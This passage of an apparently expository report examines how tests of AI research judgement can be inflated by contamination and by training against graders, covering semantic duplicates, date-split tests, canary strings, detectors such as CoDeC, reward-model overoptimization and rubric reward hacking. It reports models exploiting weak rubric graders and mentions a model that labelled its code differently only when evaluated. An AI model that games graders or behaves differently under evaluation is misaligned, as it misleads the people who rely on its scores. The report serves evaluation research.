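| ZebraLogic (ARC Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
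| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The pattern is clearest on MuSR. The model gained about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, whether it trained on exact copies or on new stories, but its score on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, barely changed. Training on corpus texts that only resembled MuSR items made little difference.

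A duplicate of a seen item resembles an unseen item only in being the same kind of puzzle, so the model must have learned something about MuSR mysteries in general. Much of this probably came from the worked answers. The student model scored about 86% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those answers and about 82% when GPT-4.1 mini wrote them. Claude Opus 4.5 itself scores 92% on MuSR and GPT-4.1 mini scores 84%, so the student ended up a little below its teacher in both cases.

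Results on the other two benchmarks fit this pattern less well. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by almost 9 points, perhaps because the altered puzzles differed too much from the originals. The earlier leak also makes this result harder to interpret, since Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles, including many in the "unseen" half.

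On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7 points, which is only about one and a half standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent. It raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by almost 12 points, the opposite of what shallow generalization would produce. The new Python solutions had a comment explaining almost every line, so they may have taught the model something about programming in general. Training on equivalent items can build real skill, and a rise on the unseen half alone doesn't show whether the model gained that skill or generalized only shallowly.

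The unchanged score on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, is also weaker evidence than it looks. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on that test, so it might not have detected a modest improvement in detective reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this and recommend controls on which the model already scores well above chance.

### Contamination at natural rates

Nobody trains a model on nothing but duplicates of one test, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic dose. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were true duplicates, which works out at about 4 duplicates of a given item in every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Out of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, they replaced 500 with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 seen items. They gave this mixture to three models, along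 with a clean version and a version with exact copies. After ten passes through the data, accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Half | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

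On the unseen half, models fine-tuned with semantic duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data. (The paper's first version reported a gain of around 15% from a realistic amount of duplicates.) The result for Olmo 3 is the least reliable of the three. Its gain appeared only late in training, and part of the gap arose because the clean model fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten, which is no better than guessing on these two-suspect mysteries.

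"Natural" describes the rate for a single item. Because all 125 items had duplicates, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data, a large share for one type of puzzle. The rate also comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are extremely common in training data. The search found far fewer duplicates for each CodeForces problem, and a test of research judgement might have fewer still.

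The experiments used small models on puzzles and short programs, and larger models may respond differently. Spiesberger and colleagues expect the largest developers' training data to contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's, partly because those developers now generate rephrased text. More duplicates would make the problem worse, but the researchers could not check for them because the data is secret.

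### What this means for a held-out half

Test makers often keep half of a test private as a check on the public half. If a model does much better on the public items, it has probably seen them. This check worked well for exact copies in the experiment at natural rates, where Qwen3-8B scored 34 points higher on the seen half than on the unseen half. With semantic duplicates, the gap was under 5 points because both scores had risen together, so someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that the test was nearly free of contamination.

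Rewording the items does not solve this. *CleanScore* (2026) points out that checking for a drop in score on reworded public items can detect only the difference between the old wording and the new. On MuSR, what the model had learned worked just as well on entirely new stories, so rewording would probably not have lowered its score.

Suppose Baig and colleagues published half of TASTE's 92 pairs and kept the rest private. Both halves would come from the same source, because one model wrote all the proposals and the same ten researchers rated them. A developer who trained on the published half, or on many texts like it, could therefore raise the private score without seeing any of the private pairs. The statistical bounds on adaptive reuse would still hold, since the developer would have learned nothing about the private pairs. But those bounds cover only new pairs from the same source, so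 the score could mislead anyone who took it as evidence about other research.

Training on related text can also affect a model more than training on the specific document an auditor is worried about. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran a late stage of a 1-billion-parameter model's training with several thousand extra documents. The research papers they inserted became easier for the model to predict, but so did papers they held out. This general shift was almost twice as large as the additional effect of inserting a particular paper. They measured how predictable the text was, not whether the model answered questions better.

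Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a serious objection to their concern, which is that developers may not need models that generalize far if they can train on examples of every common task until nothing important is unfamiliar. This may work for beginners' Python, but it is much less convincing for deference, which would extend to research that nobody has done before.

### Equivalents of a research-judgement item

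Nobody appears to have searched a training corpus for equivalents of research-judgement items, so we can only infer what they would look like. For the prompt-injection item, the blog post imagined earlier would be a close equivalent. So would a peer review in which the reviewer says that the extra attacks used to test a new defence all come from known families, and recommends testing on families the defence was not tuned against.

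A more distant equivalent might come from another field, such as an article on spam filters that explains why a filter should be tested on entire types of spam that its designers left out when building it. The article would share no vocabulary with the item, but it would contain the reasoning that leads to the keyed answer. This kind of equivalent, a different problem with the same solution, was the most common among the CodeForces duplicates.

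The analogy has an important limit, because an algorithm either solves a programming problem or doesn't, while a blog post gives an opinion and another post may argue the opposite. Exposure could therefore push a model away from the keyed answer as well as towards it. Automating the search would also be hard, because a judge would have to decide whether two arguments about research make the same point, which itself takes research judgement.

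Peer reviews are probably the most direct source of leaked verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research ideas from unsound ones, draws on submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviews are public, so a model may have read what reviewers said about the idea it is judging. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that contamination most affects benchmarks of reproduction and discovery, because their targets come from published papers that models have very likely trained on.

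SoundnessBench also gives a reason not to assume that this helps. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognized 97% of the sound proposals but only 4% of the unsound ones, so it approved nearly everything. A model that remembered the reviewers' verdicts should have caught more of the unsound proposals. A model can be trained on reviews without connecting them to a rewritten proposal.

A small experiment by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, suggests that a leaked answer has more effect when its question leaks with it. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on reading-comprehension items in several forms. Exact text left the strongest trace in the model's behaviour, and paraphrases left a weaker one. Answers without their questions left no trace beyond the drift that also appeared in clean training runs. With a model this small, the result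 may well not carry over to questions about research. If it does, a stray remark that "the held-out families idea was the good one" would do less damage than a post that sets out both options.

### Leaked outcomes and preferences

The experiment closest to a leak of research outcomes tested forecasting. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that they removed the outcomes for one copy. The text included news-style documents about real forecasting questions, which told the other copy what had happened. The researchers randomly assigned between 0 and 64 documents to each of 988 questions. Both models then gave probabilities, which the researchers scored by squared error, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0).

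The advantage of the model that had seen outcomes grew with every increase in the number of documents, from about 0.01 after one document to 0.063 after 64. It had no advantage on questions without documents. The advantage was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. A leak therefore does the most damage on hard questions, which best separate good judgement from ordinary competence.

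Even faint traces of leaked information can improve a forecast. If a leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth, the error shrinks to (1 − w) times its former size, which removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error. A leak that moves the forecast halfway therefore removes 75% of the squared error. This formula fitted most groups of questions but overstated the gain on the hardest. It also doesn't carry over directly to a choice between two proposals, where a leak affects the result only if it changes which one the model picks.

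Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the model also learned to favour "no" in general, which did little harm to its scores on earlier questions but lowered them on later ones. This is again inference, but training on the results in research papers could similarly teach a model to predict that most ideas work, because researchers publish ideas that worked far more often than ideas that failed. That bias would raise the model's score on a test built from published papers but mislead a team using the model to choose among untried projects.

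Some researchers openly train models on research outcomes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on 720,341 pairs of papers labelled by citation counts, then tested it on papers from after the training period and on pairs labelled by ICLR review scores. *Merit or networks?* (2026) uses a model fine-tuned on publication outcomes in economics. The model places about 70% of held-out papers in the correct one of four journal tiers, compared with about 30% for leading general-purpose models and 25% for guessing.

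Neither project involves a leak, but a model trained on hundreds of thousands of citation pairs would be in much the same position on a citation-based test such as TastyBench as Olmo 3 was on the unseen half of MuSR. A high score might reflect good research judgement or detailed knowledge of what gets cited. *Merit or networks?* describes its model's grades as predictions of quality from the text, not as measures of intrinsic merit.

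Preference labels can leak even when no test item does, if the same model supplies both the training data and the verdicts. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested AI judges on models trained on text the judge had generated. In most pairings, the judge strongly favoured the model trained on its own output. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a similar bias in RewardBench, a test for programs that score AI answers. GPT-4 decided which answers counted as correct for some of the items, which favours programs trained on GPT-4's preferences. A test of research judgement would have the same weakness if one model helped to write the answer key and developers trained other models on its judgements about research.

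## Checking whether released models have already seen the answers

In the training experiments, researchers chose the data themselves, so they knew which models had seen the test. An evaluator who receives a finished model usually doesn't know whether it has, because few developers publish their training data. Nor can an outsider retrain the model without the suspected leak. The evaluator can build a test from results that appeared after the model's training ended, or look for traces of the test items in the model's behaviour. Researchers have tried the first approach on research judgement. The evidence about the second comes mostly from ordinary text, school mathematics and exam questions, so applying it to research judgement is an extrapolation.

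### Predicting results from after the training cutoff

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a large date-split test. Each item gives a research goal and describes two ideas for reaching it, such as two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). The model predicts which idea will do better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answer is the idea that won on more of those benchmarks, according to the results tables of published papers. They compared ideas only within a single paper, because different papers may test methods under different conditions.

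A language model extracted the ideas and results, and 16 students checked the test items against the original papers. The rate of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking, yielding 1,585 verified test pairs. Another 6,000 pairs, which the students did not check, served as training data.

The main model in the study, GPT-4.1, had a training cutoff of 1 June 2024, and every test pair included at least one idea that appeared after that date. The full system combined a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a program that searched for related papers. The program could retrieve only papers from before the cutoff, since a later paper might have contained the answer.

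| Who made the predictions | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning | Full test | 51.9% |
| Full system | Full test | 77.0% |
| Full system | 45 language-processing pairs | 64.4% |
| Majority vote of five experts | Same 45 pairs | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | Same 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| Full system | 33 unpublished pairs | 63.6% |

Wen and colleagues describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule complicates this. They showed each model every pair of ideas twice, in swapped order, and counted the answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that chose at random each time would score 25%. A score of 52% could therefore come from a model that guesses but picks the same idea in both orders, or from one that has some ability to identify the better idea but often changes its answer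 with the order.

The comparison with people is also less decisive than it looks. The 25 experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Their majority votes were right on 22 of the 45 pairs, and the system was right on 29. That gap is about one and a half standard errors if their mistakes are independent of the system's. The 60% accuracy for the best experts is probably too high, because Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their results on the same pairs.

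### How well the date split kept the answers out

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge cutoff was September 2021, on the same training pairs. Its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They take this as evidence that the data contains no trivial shortcut, since a weaker model could also have learned it. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more about recent AI research.

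Recent knowledge is a legitimate advantage unless it includes the test ideas themselves. Conference papers often circulate as preprints months before official publication, so a model may have read a paper that officially appeared after its cutoff. A date split is reliable only if the test maker dates each paper by its earliest public version. The stated cutoff may also be approximate, because developers sometimes add newer text in later stages of training.

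The strongest check in the study doesn't depend on dates, because it used ideas and results that nobody had put online. Wen and colleagues obtained 35 ideas from an earlier project, about half written by an AI system and half by experts. Researchers had already carried out the experiments, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. Removing ties left Wen and colleagues with 33 pairs, each with a new idea and its baseline. Their system was right on 21 of them.

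With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%. It includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the 77% from the main test, so the result can neither confirm that the system can judge unpublished ideas nor show that leaked information raised its main score. A larger check would take a lot of work, since even this one relied on more than 3,600 hours of research.

### Why a date-split test expires

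Wen and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their evaluation because its training cutoff was November 2024, five months into the test period. (Their introduction still lists it among the models that did no better than guessing.) The test was therefore already unusable for one leading model before the paper came out in June 2025. A model whose training data extends past June 2025 could have read every paper in the test, including the results tables. If it scored higher than GPT-4.1, nobody could tell whether it had better judgement or just remembered those papers.

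An evaluator can drop the pairs that are older than the new model's cutoff, but the test then shrinks with each generation of models. Replacing items on a schedule avoids this if new results keep arriving. A test that draws on an outside record therefore depends on someone maintaining that record. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models on a similar task. Its data came from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. The researchers copied the records shortly before the site shut down, though they expect their method to work with other leaderboards.

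### Keeping the answers out of reach during the test

A model with web access might look up an outcome that it never saw in training. Wen and colleagues filtered search results by date to prevent this. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed web access altogether by running models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with a fixed set of files and a few tools for analysing them.

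In one task, the files contain papers from language-processing conferences between 2021 and 2024, with their citation counts. The model receives the titles, abstracts and authors of four papers from 2025 and predicts which will have the most citations. All four come from the same conference and year, so they have had the same amount of time to be cited. Other tasks involve conference awards, researchers' future topics and scores on AI benchmarks. The full test has more than 30,000 items.

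The sandbox controls what a model can look up but doesn't affect what it learned in training. The evidence in the files ends in 2024 for every model, but a model's training data may run into 2025, in which case it could have learned which of the 2025 papers won awards.

To check whether models had memorized the awards, Ye and colleagues added award questions about papers from the earlier period. If a model scores much higher on the older papers, it has probably memorized some of their awards. Similar scores would be harder to interpret, because the model's training data might have included neither set of awards or both.

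### Withholding research that already exists

These tests cover predictions, but a developer who plans to defer to an AI system also wants to know whether it could have made the discoveries itself. The safety researcher Joshua Clymer has proposed withholding the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 and seeing how much of it an AI rediscovers. This would test the system on the kind of work the developer wants to hand over, and people already have some idea which lines of research proved useful.

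Current models have already been trained on the research to be withheld. Instructing a model to ignore it would not remove it, so the developer would have to train a new model without it. Deleting the papers would be easier than finding all the blog posts, lecture notes, code and later papers that repeat their ideas, because such soft contamination is hard to detect. The developer could instead discard all text written since 2020, but the resulting model would also have no information about the language models that much of that research is about.

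Using unpublished projects, as Redwood Research suggests, avoids the retraining, but organizations have a limited number of them. A third option is to use papers that appeared after a model's cutoff and hide their later experiments. Researchers tried this in August 2026, but their check for memorization went wrong.

### When models report that they remember a paper

The researchers took four recent AI safety papers, kept each paper's main finding and removed the follow-up experiments. They asked seven models to propose up to 64 experiments that a complete version of the paper would include. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged how many of the removed experiments each model had proposed. The task tests whether a model can identify what further evidence a finding needs, which is one part of research judgement.

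Because training cutoffs are imprecise, the researchers also showed each model the shortened paper and asked whether it recognized the work or could recall any of the hidden experiments. Two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, reported remembering a paper about alignment pretraining. The researchers labelled both as contaminated and excluded them from the combined result for that paper. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score on the paper, 5.2 of the nine hidden experiments.

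When the study appeared online, a reader objected that this was impossible. Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, two months before the paper came out, and listed Sonnet 4.6's knowledge cutoff as May 2025. It was also odd that these two models appeared to remember the paper when Fable 5, a newer and more capable model, did not. The researchers accepted the objection, said they had reported the wrong cutoff dates, and suggested that weaker models may be more likely to falsely report remembering something.

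They then gave the models only the title of each paper and asked them to guess the authors' surnames, repeating this four times. No model named any of the alignment pretraining paper's six authors, which fits the reader's view that no model had memorized the paper.

But three models named four of the five people who wrote another paper, about conditional misalignment. Those four had also written a well-known paper from February 2025 on models trained to write insecure code, so the models could have read that earlier paper and guessed that the same people wrote the new one. All three models missed the fifth author, who had not worked on the earlier paper. On two other papers, the models' only correct guesses were common surnames, Li and Wang.

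Knowing the authors also did not help the models with the task. The author probe's strongest warning was for the conditional misalignment paper, but all seven models together recovered only two of that paper's seven hidden experiments, the lowest share for any of the four papers.

The reader proposed a more direct test. An evaluator would give a model a paper's title and authors, ask it to recall as much of the paper as it can, and then ask the same of an older model that cannot have read it. The older model's answers would show how much a model can guess from the title and authors alone. When the reader tried the recall question on Fable 5, the model offered only reasonable guesses about the alignment pretraining paper. But it recalled that in an earlier paper by the reader, a model added certain labels to its code only when it was being evaluated, an odd detail that would be hard to guess.

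This design is better because it includes an example of real recall for comparison. Its weakness is that the older model will usually also be less capable. A newer model might reconstruct more of a paper only because it is better at guessing what researchers would do, which is the ability the original study was meant to measure. Reproducing a paper's specific, arbitrary details is therefore stronger evidence of memory than reproducing its sensible experiments.

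The researchers and the reader agreed that memorization had probably not affected the results. The false alarm still removed the top scorer on one paper from the combined result. The check would have been just as unreliable when it cleared a model, because a model that trained on a paper may fail to recognize a shortened version of it.

### Canary strings

Before publishing a test, its maker can prepare for this problem by adding a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an evaluator can then give a model the beginning of the string and see whether it completes the rest. Nobody could guess a long enough string, so a correct completion is strong evidence that the model trained on a page containing it. Careful developers can also search for the string and delete the pages that contain it before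 training.

A failure to complete the canary string is much weaker evidence than a successful completion. The model may have seen the string too few times to memorize it, or someone may have copied the items without it. A developer could also remove the string and keep the rest of the page. In the prompt-injection example, a canary in the test file would not appear in a forum post where a rater describes the item from memory, or in the post by the blogger who independently makes the same argument.

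### How CoDeC looks for familiarity

Most tests contain no canary, and statistical detectors try to fill the gap by measuring how a model responds to the test's text. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced a detector called CoDeC, which works in four steps:

1. Measure how much probability the model assigns to the text of a test item.
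2. Put another item from the same test in front of it and measure again.
3. Record whether the extra item made the text more or less probable.
4. Repeat this for every item. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items that became less probable.

If a test is new to a model, the extra item improves its predictions by showing the usual format and vocabulary. If the model trained on the test, it has already learned these patterns, and the extra item may disrupt a memorized sequence. Zawalski and colleagues compare this to giving a mathematician at an Olympiad the problems from past years, which would help a newcomer but not someone who had already solved them all.

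Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unfamiliar datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, partly because the extra item helps little when a dataset's items have nothing in common. In their main experiment, CoDeC gave a randomly chosen dataset that a model had trained on a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one 99.9% of the time. Simpler measures of how predictable the text is did so 76% to 90% of the time.

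This figure overstates how well CoDeC would work on a single benchmark. The familiar datasets were parts of large training collections, while the unfamiliar ones included recent benchmarks, news and websites, so the two groups differed in the kind of text as well as in whether the model had trained on them. Zawalski and colleagues also found that after a model trained on some questions from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, CoDeC gave high scores to MMLU questions the model had not seen.

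They regard this sensitivity to related text as an advantage, because training on close equivalents can also inflate a score. They acknowledge that, as a result, a high score cannot prove that a particular test was in the training data.

CoDeC gives fairly stable results with about 100 items, so TASTE, with 92, would be nearly large enough. But Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, so their style might resemble Claude models' own writing, which could raise those models' CoDeC scores even if they haven't seen the test. The method also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial developers don't provide. Evaluators can estimate them from repeated answers, but the estimates are noisier.

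### An audit of three detectors

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other detectors on 25 models with known training data. In 201 of 335 cases (60%), the detectors correctly identified whether a model had trained on a particular part of a dataset.

LLM Dataset Inference was the most accurate of the three. The evaluator supplies the suspect items and a reference set that the model hasn't seen. The method measures features such as how predictable each text is to the model, then tests statistically whether the suspect items look more familiar than the reference items. This works only if the two sets are otherwise alike. The method wrongly indicated that the OLMo 2 models had trained on the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that these questions differ from the reference questions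 in difficulty or style, and that this difference caused the false results.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates an artificial reference set, so it doesn't need a real one. With 2,000 texts per dataset, the generator was too weak, and a simple classifier could tell the artificial text from the real text without any information about the model under test. When Zarzecki and colleagues used artificial text from a generator with far more training data, the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. A test of research judgement with about a hundred items would be much too small for this method.

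CoDeC did poorly because it gave similar scores to the training and test parts of the same dataset. In the first experiment, it flagged both parts every time, so it was right in half the cases. Across the whole audit, LLM Dataset Inference was right in 105 of 144 cases, CoDeC in 71 of 144 and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 25 of 47, with inconclusive results counted as wrong.

In about 220 of the 335 cases, the model had not trained on the data, so a rule that always answered "not trained on it" would have been right more often than the three detectors were. Yet that rule would never find a leak. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a detector's value, which depends on how many leaks it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

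In the audit, LLM Dataset Inference detected 23 of 48 cases of real training and raised 14 false alarms among the other 96 cases. If these error rates apply and an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a test, a positive result raises that probability to about 77%. A clean result lowers it only to about 38%, so an evaluator who was worried before the check should still be worried afterwards.

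Zarzecki and colleagues seem to overlook this when they turn to commercial models whose training data is secret. LLM Dataset Inference flagged several model families on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not Google's Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on the questions. This is plausible, but the audit's error rates do not support so strong a conclusion.

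### How large a leak could go unnoticed

A clean result is more informative if the evaluator knows what size of leak the check would have found. Shihab and colleagues show how to estimate this. Suppose a share α of a test's m items leaked, and a detector gives each item a familiarity score. Let e be the gap between the average scores of leaked and unleaked items, measured in standard deviations. The leak then raises the average score of the whole test by αe, while chance moves that average by about 1/√m. To have an 80% chance of finding the leak, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the rise must be about 2.5 times as large as the typical chance movement. The smallest leak that the detector can reliably find is therefore:

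α ≈ 2.5 / (e√m)

In their reading-comprehension experiment, which used four copies of each leaked item, the gap was about 1.0 standard deviations for exact text, 0.7 for paraphrases and zero for answers without their questions. With TASTE's 92 items, a detector with these gaps could reliably detect a leak if 26% of the items had leaked as exact text, or 37% as paraphrases. If only the answers had leaked, it would flag the leak no more often than it raises false alarms. The gaps could be quite different for research proposals.

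A leak below these limits could escape a competent audit and still give a model the top score. Twenty-six per cent of 92 items is about 24. A model that had memorised the keyed answers to those 24 and guessed on the other 68 would score about 63% on average, higher than any model that Baig and colleagues tested.

The formula also underestimated the number of items needed every time Shihab and colleagues tried it, on nine combinations of models and texts that had passed their validity checks. A detector that should have found 80% of leaks found between 1% and 74%. They also developed a method that gives a guaranteed minimum for the share of leaked items. To confirm a leak of 10% to 20%, it would need groups of 3,500 to 79,000 items, far more than any expert-rated test is likely to have.

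An outsider usually cannot do the calculation for a closed commercial model, because measuring the gap e requires items that were definitely in the training data and comparable items that definitely were not. Normally, only the developer can supply these. Without them, finding no leak may mean either that the test was not in the training data or that the detector cannot recognize a leak.

### What an evaluator can claim from a clean result

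With suitable controls, an evaluator can make a limited claim, for instance that the check had an 80% chance of detecting a word-for-word leak of a quarter of the items and found none. The claim does not cover paraphrases or leaked verdicts unless the evaluator has tested the detector on those too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that auditors record what kind of leak they looked for, what access they had and how often their detector raises false alarms. It also points out that detectors can only find past contamination, so the next version of the model needs a new check. Even a correct clean result would not rule out overoptimization or learned rater preferences.

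Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data remain the best evidence against contamination. A developer can search its own data for the test items instead of inferring their presence from a model's behaviour, and an outside auditor with access could repeat the search. But a search for matching words would miss soft contamination. Unpublished results are safer for testing a model that has already been trained, provided the researchers who hold them have kept them inaccessible to all developers.

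## Experiments on training against a grader's score

Keeping the answers secret protects a test from leaks, but not from a developer who trains a model against the grader, because that training needs only the scores. Researchers have studied this mostly with chat assistants, medical and science questions, programming, and alignment tests, so the results below apply to research judgement only by analogy.

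### How score and quality part

The program that graded the model's proposals in the earlier example could have learned to reward mentions of baselines because the better proposals in its training data usually named one. Rewarding baselines therefore improves the model's proposals at first. Once every proposal names a baseline, the model can still raise its score by adding four more. Hardly any of the proposals in the training data had that many, so the program is extrapolating when it scores such proposals, and eventually the extra baselines leave too little room for the experiment.

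Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large grading model, the "gold" grader, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller graders on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller grader and checked the results with the gold grader.

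They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the small grader picks its favourite. To measure how far each method had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes answers from the optimized model and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they have become than they were under the original model. For best-of-n there is an exact formula:

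KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With 16 answers, ln 16 is 2.773 and 15/16 is 0.938, so the KL is 1.835. With 1,000 answers it is 5.9, and with 60,000 it is 10.0.

Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, counted from the original model's level, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the small grader. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, with the score in standard deviations.

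| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 answers are enough to get 90% of the possible gain, and the decline is still slight at 1,000 answers. A developer who tracked only the small grader's score would see it rise all the way down the table.

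Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The curve bent down less with larger graders. A larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, though the study compared only two sizes. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the small graders were barely better than chance. The ten researchers in TASTE supplied only about 150 ratings. Today's models learn from fewer examples than those of 2022, but a program fitted to that many ratings would probably still be a poor grader to train against.

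Random error in the grader cannot explain the decline in quality by itself. Suppose a mark is true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves. Selecting for high marks then raises both, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, quality keeps rising at half the rate of the mark. A fall in quality requires another kind of error, such as a grader that has learned to reward longer answers and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues think such failures, on answers unlike those in the grader's training data, caused most of the decline they saw.

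Later work supports the general shape of the curve better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate grader, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the number of labels. A test maker with only a few expert raters would need such a law.

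### Rubric graders

Developers now often grade open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such grades to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models from different developers marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

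Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the grader that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Those figures only cover answers that nobody had optimized, and training steered the model towards the cases that the grader got wrong. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other model was still improving when training ended.

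The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The grader credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. A grader using a research rubric could make all three errors. If a criterion requires a proposal to hold out whole families of attack and to measure how quickly protection declines, a plan that only mentions attack families might get full credit.

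Training with the strong grader did not solve the whole problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who rated overall quality without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric mostly lists what an answer should contain, and it is hard to list in advance everything that a good answer leaves out. This could matter a great deal for research proposals, because good judgement includes knowing which experiments to skip. However, all the judges in this comparison were language models, so the results show that the two ways of judging disagree, but not which is right.

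Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable it found them with the rubric hidden. The gap between this probability and the one with the rubric in view stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak grader's score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

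Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model cannot rely on any one criterion, but this cannot help if the rubric was missing a criterion to begin with. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which of a grader's known flaws a model will exploit.

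The closest work to research judgement is *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which trains models to write research plans. Its instructions forbid a model to praise its own plan or say that it meets a requirement. This rule seems wise because *MetaRubric* (2026) describes graders giving high marks to empty assurances and defensive qualifications when the required content was entirely missing.

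### Graders that reason before marking

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Gao's design to test the expectation that a grader is harder to fool if it reasons before giving a mark. Smaller graders were trained on marks from the gold grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Some gave a mark immediately and others reasoned first. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds agreed with the gold grader about equally well.

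When models trained against the graders that did not reason, the gold score rose and then fell, as in 2022. Models trained against the reasoning graders earned very high marks from the gold grader too, even on new prompts.

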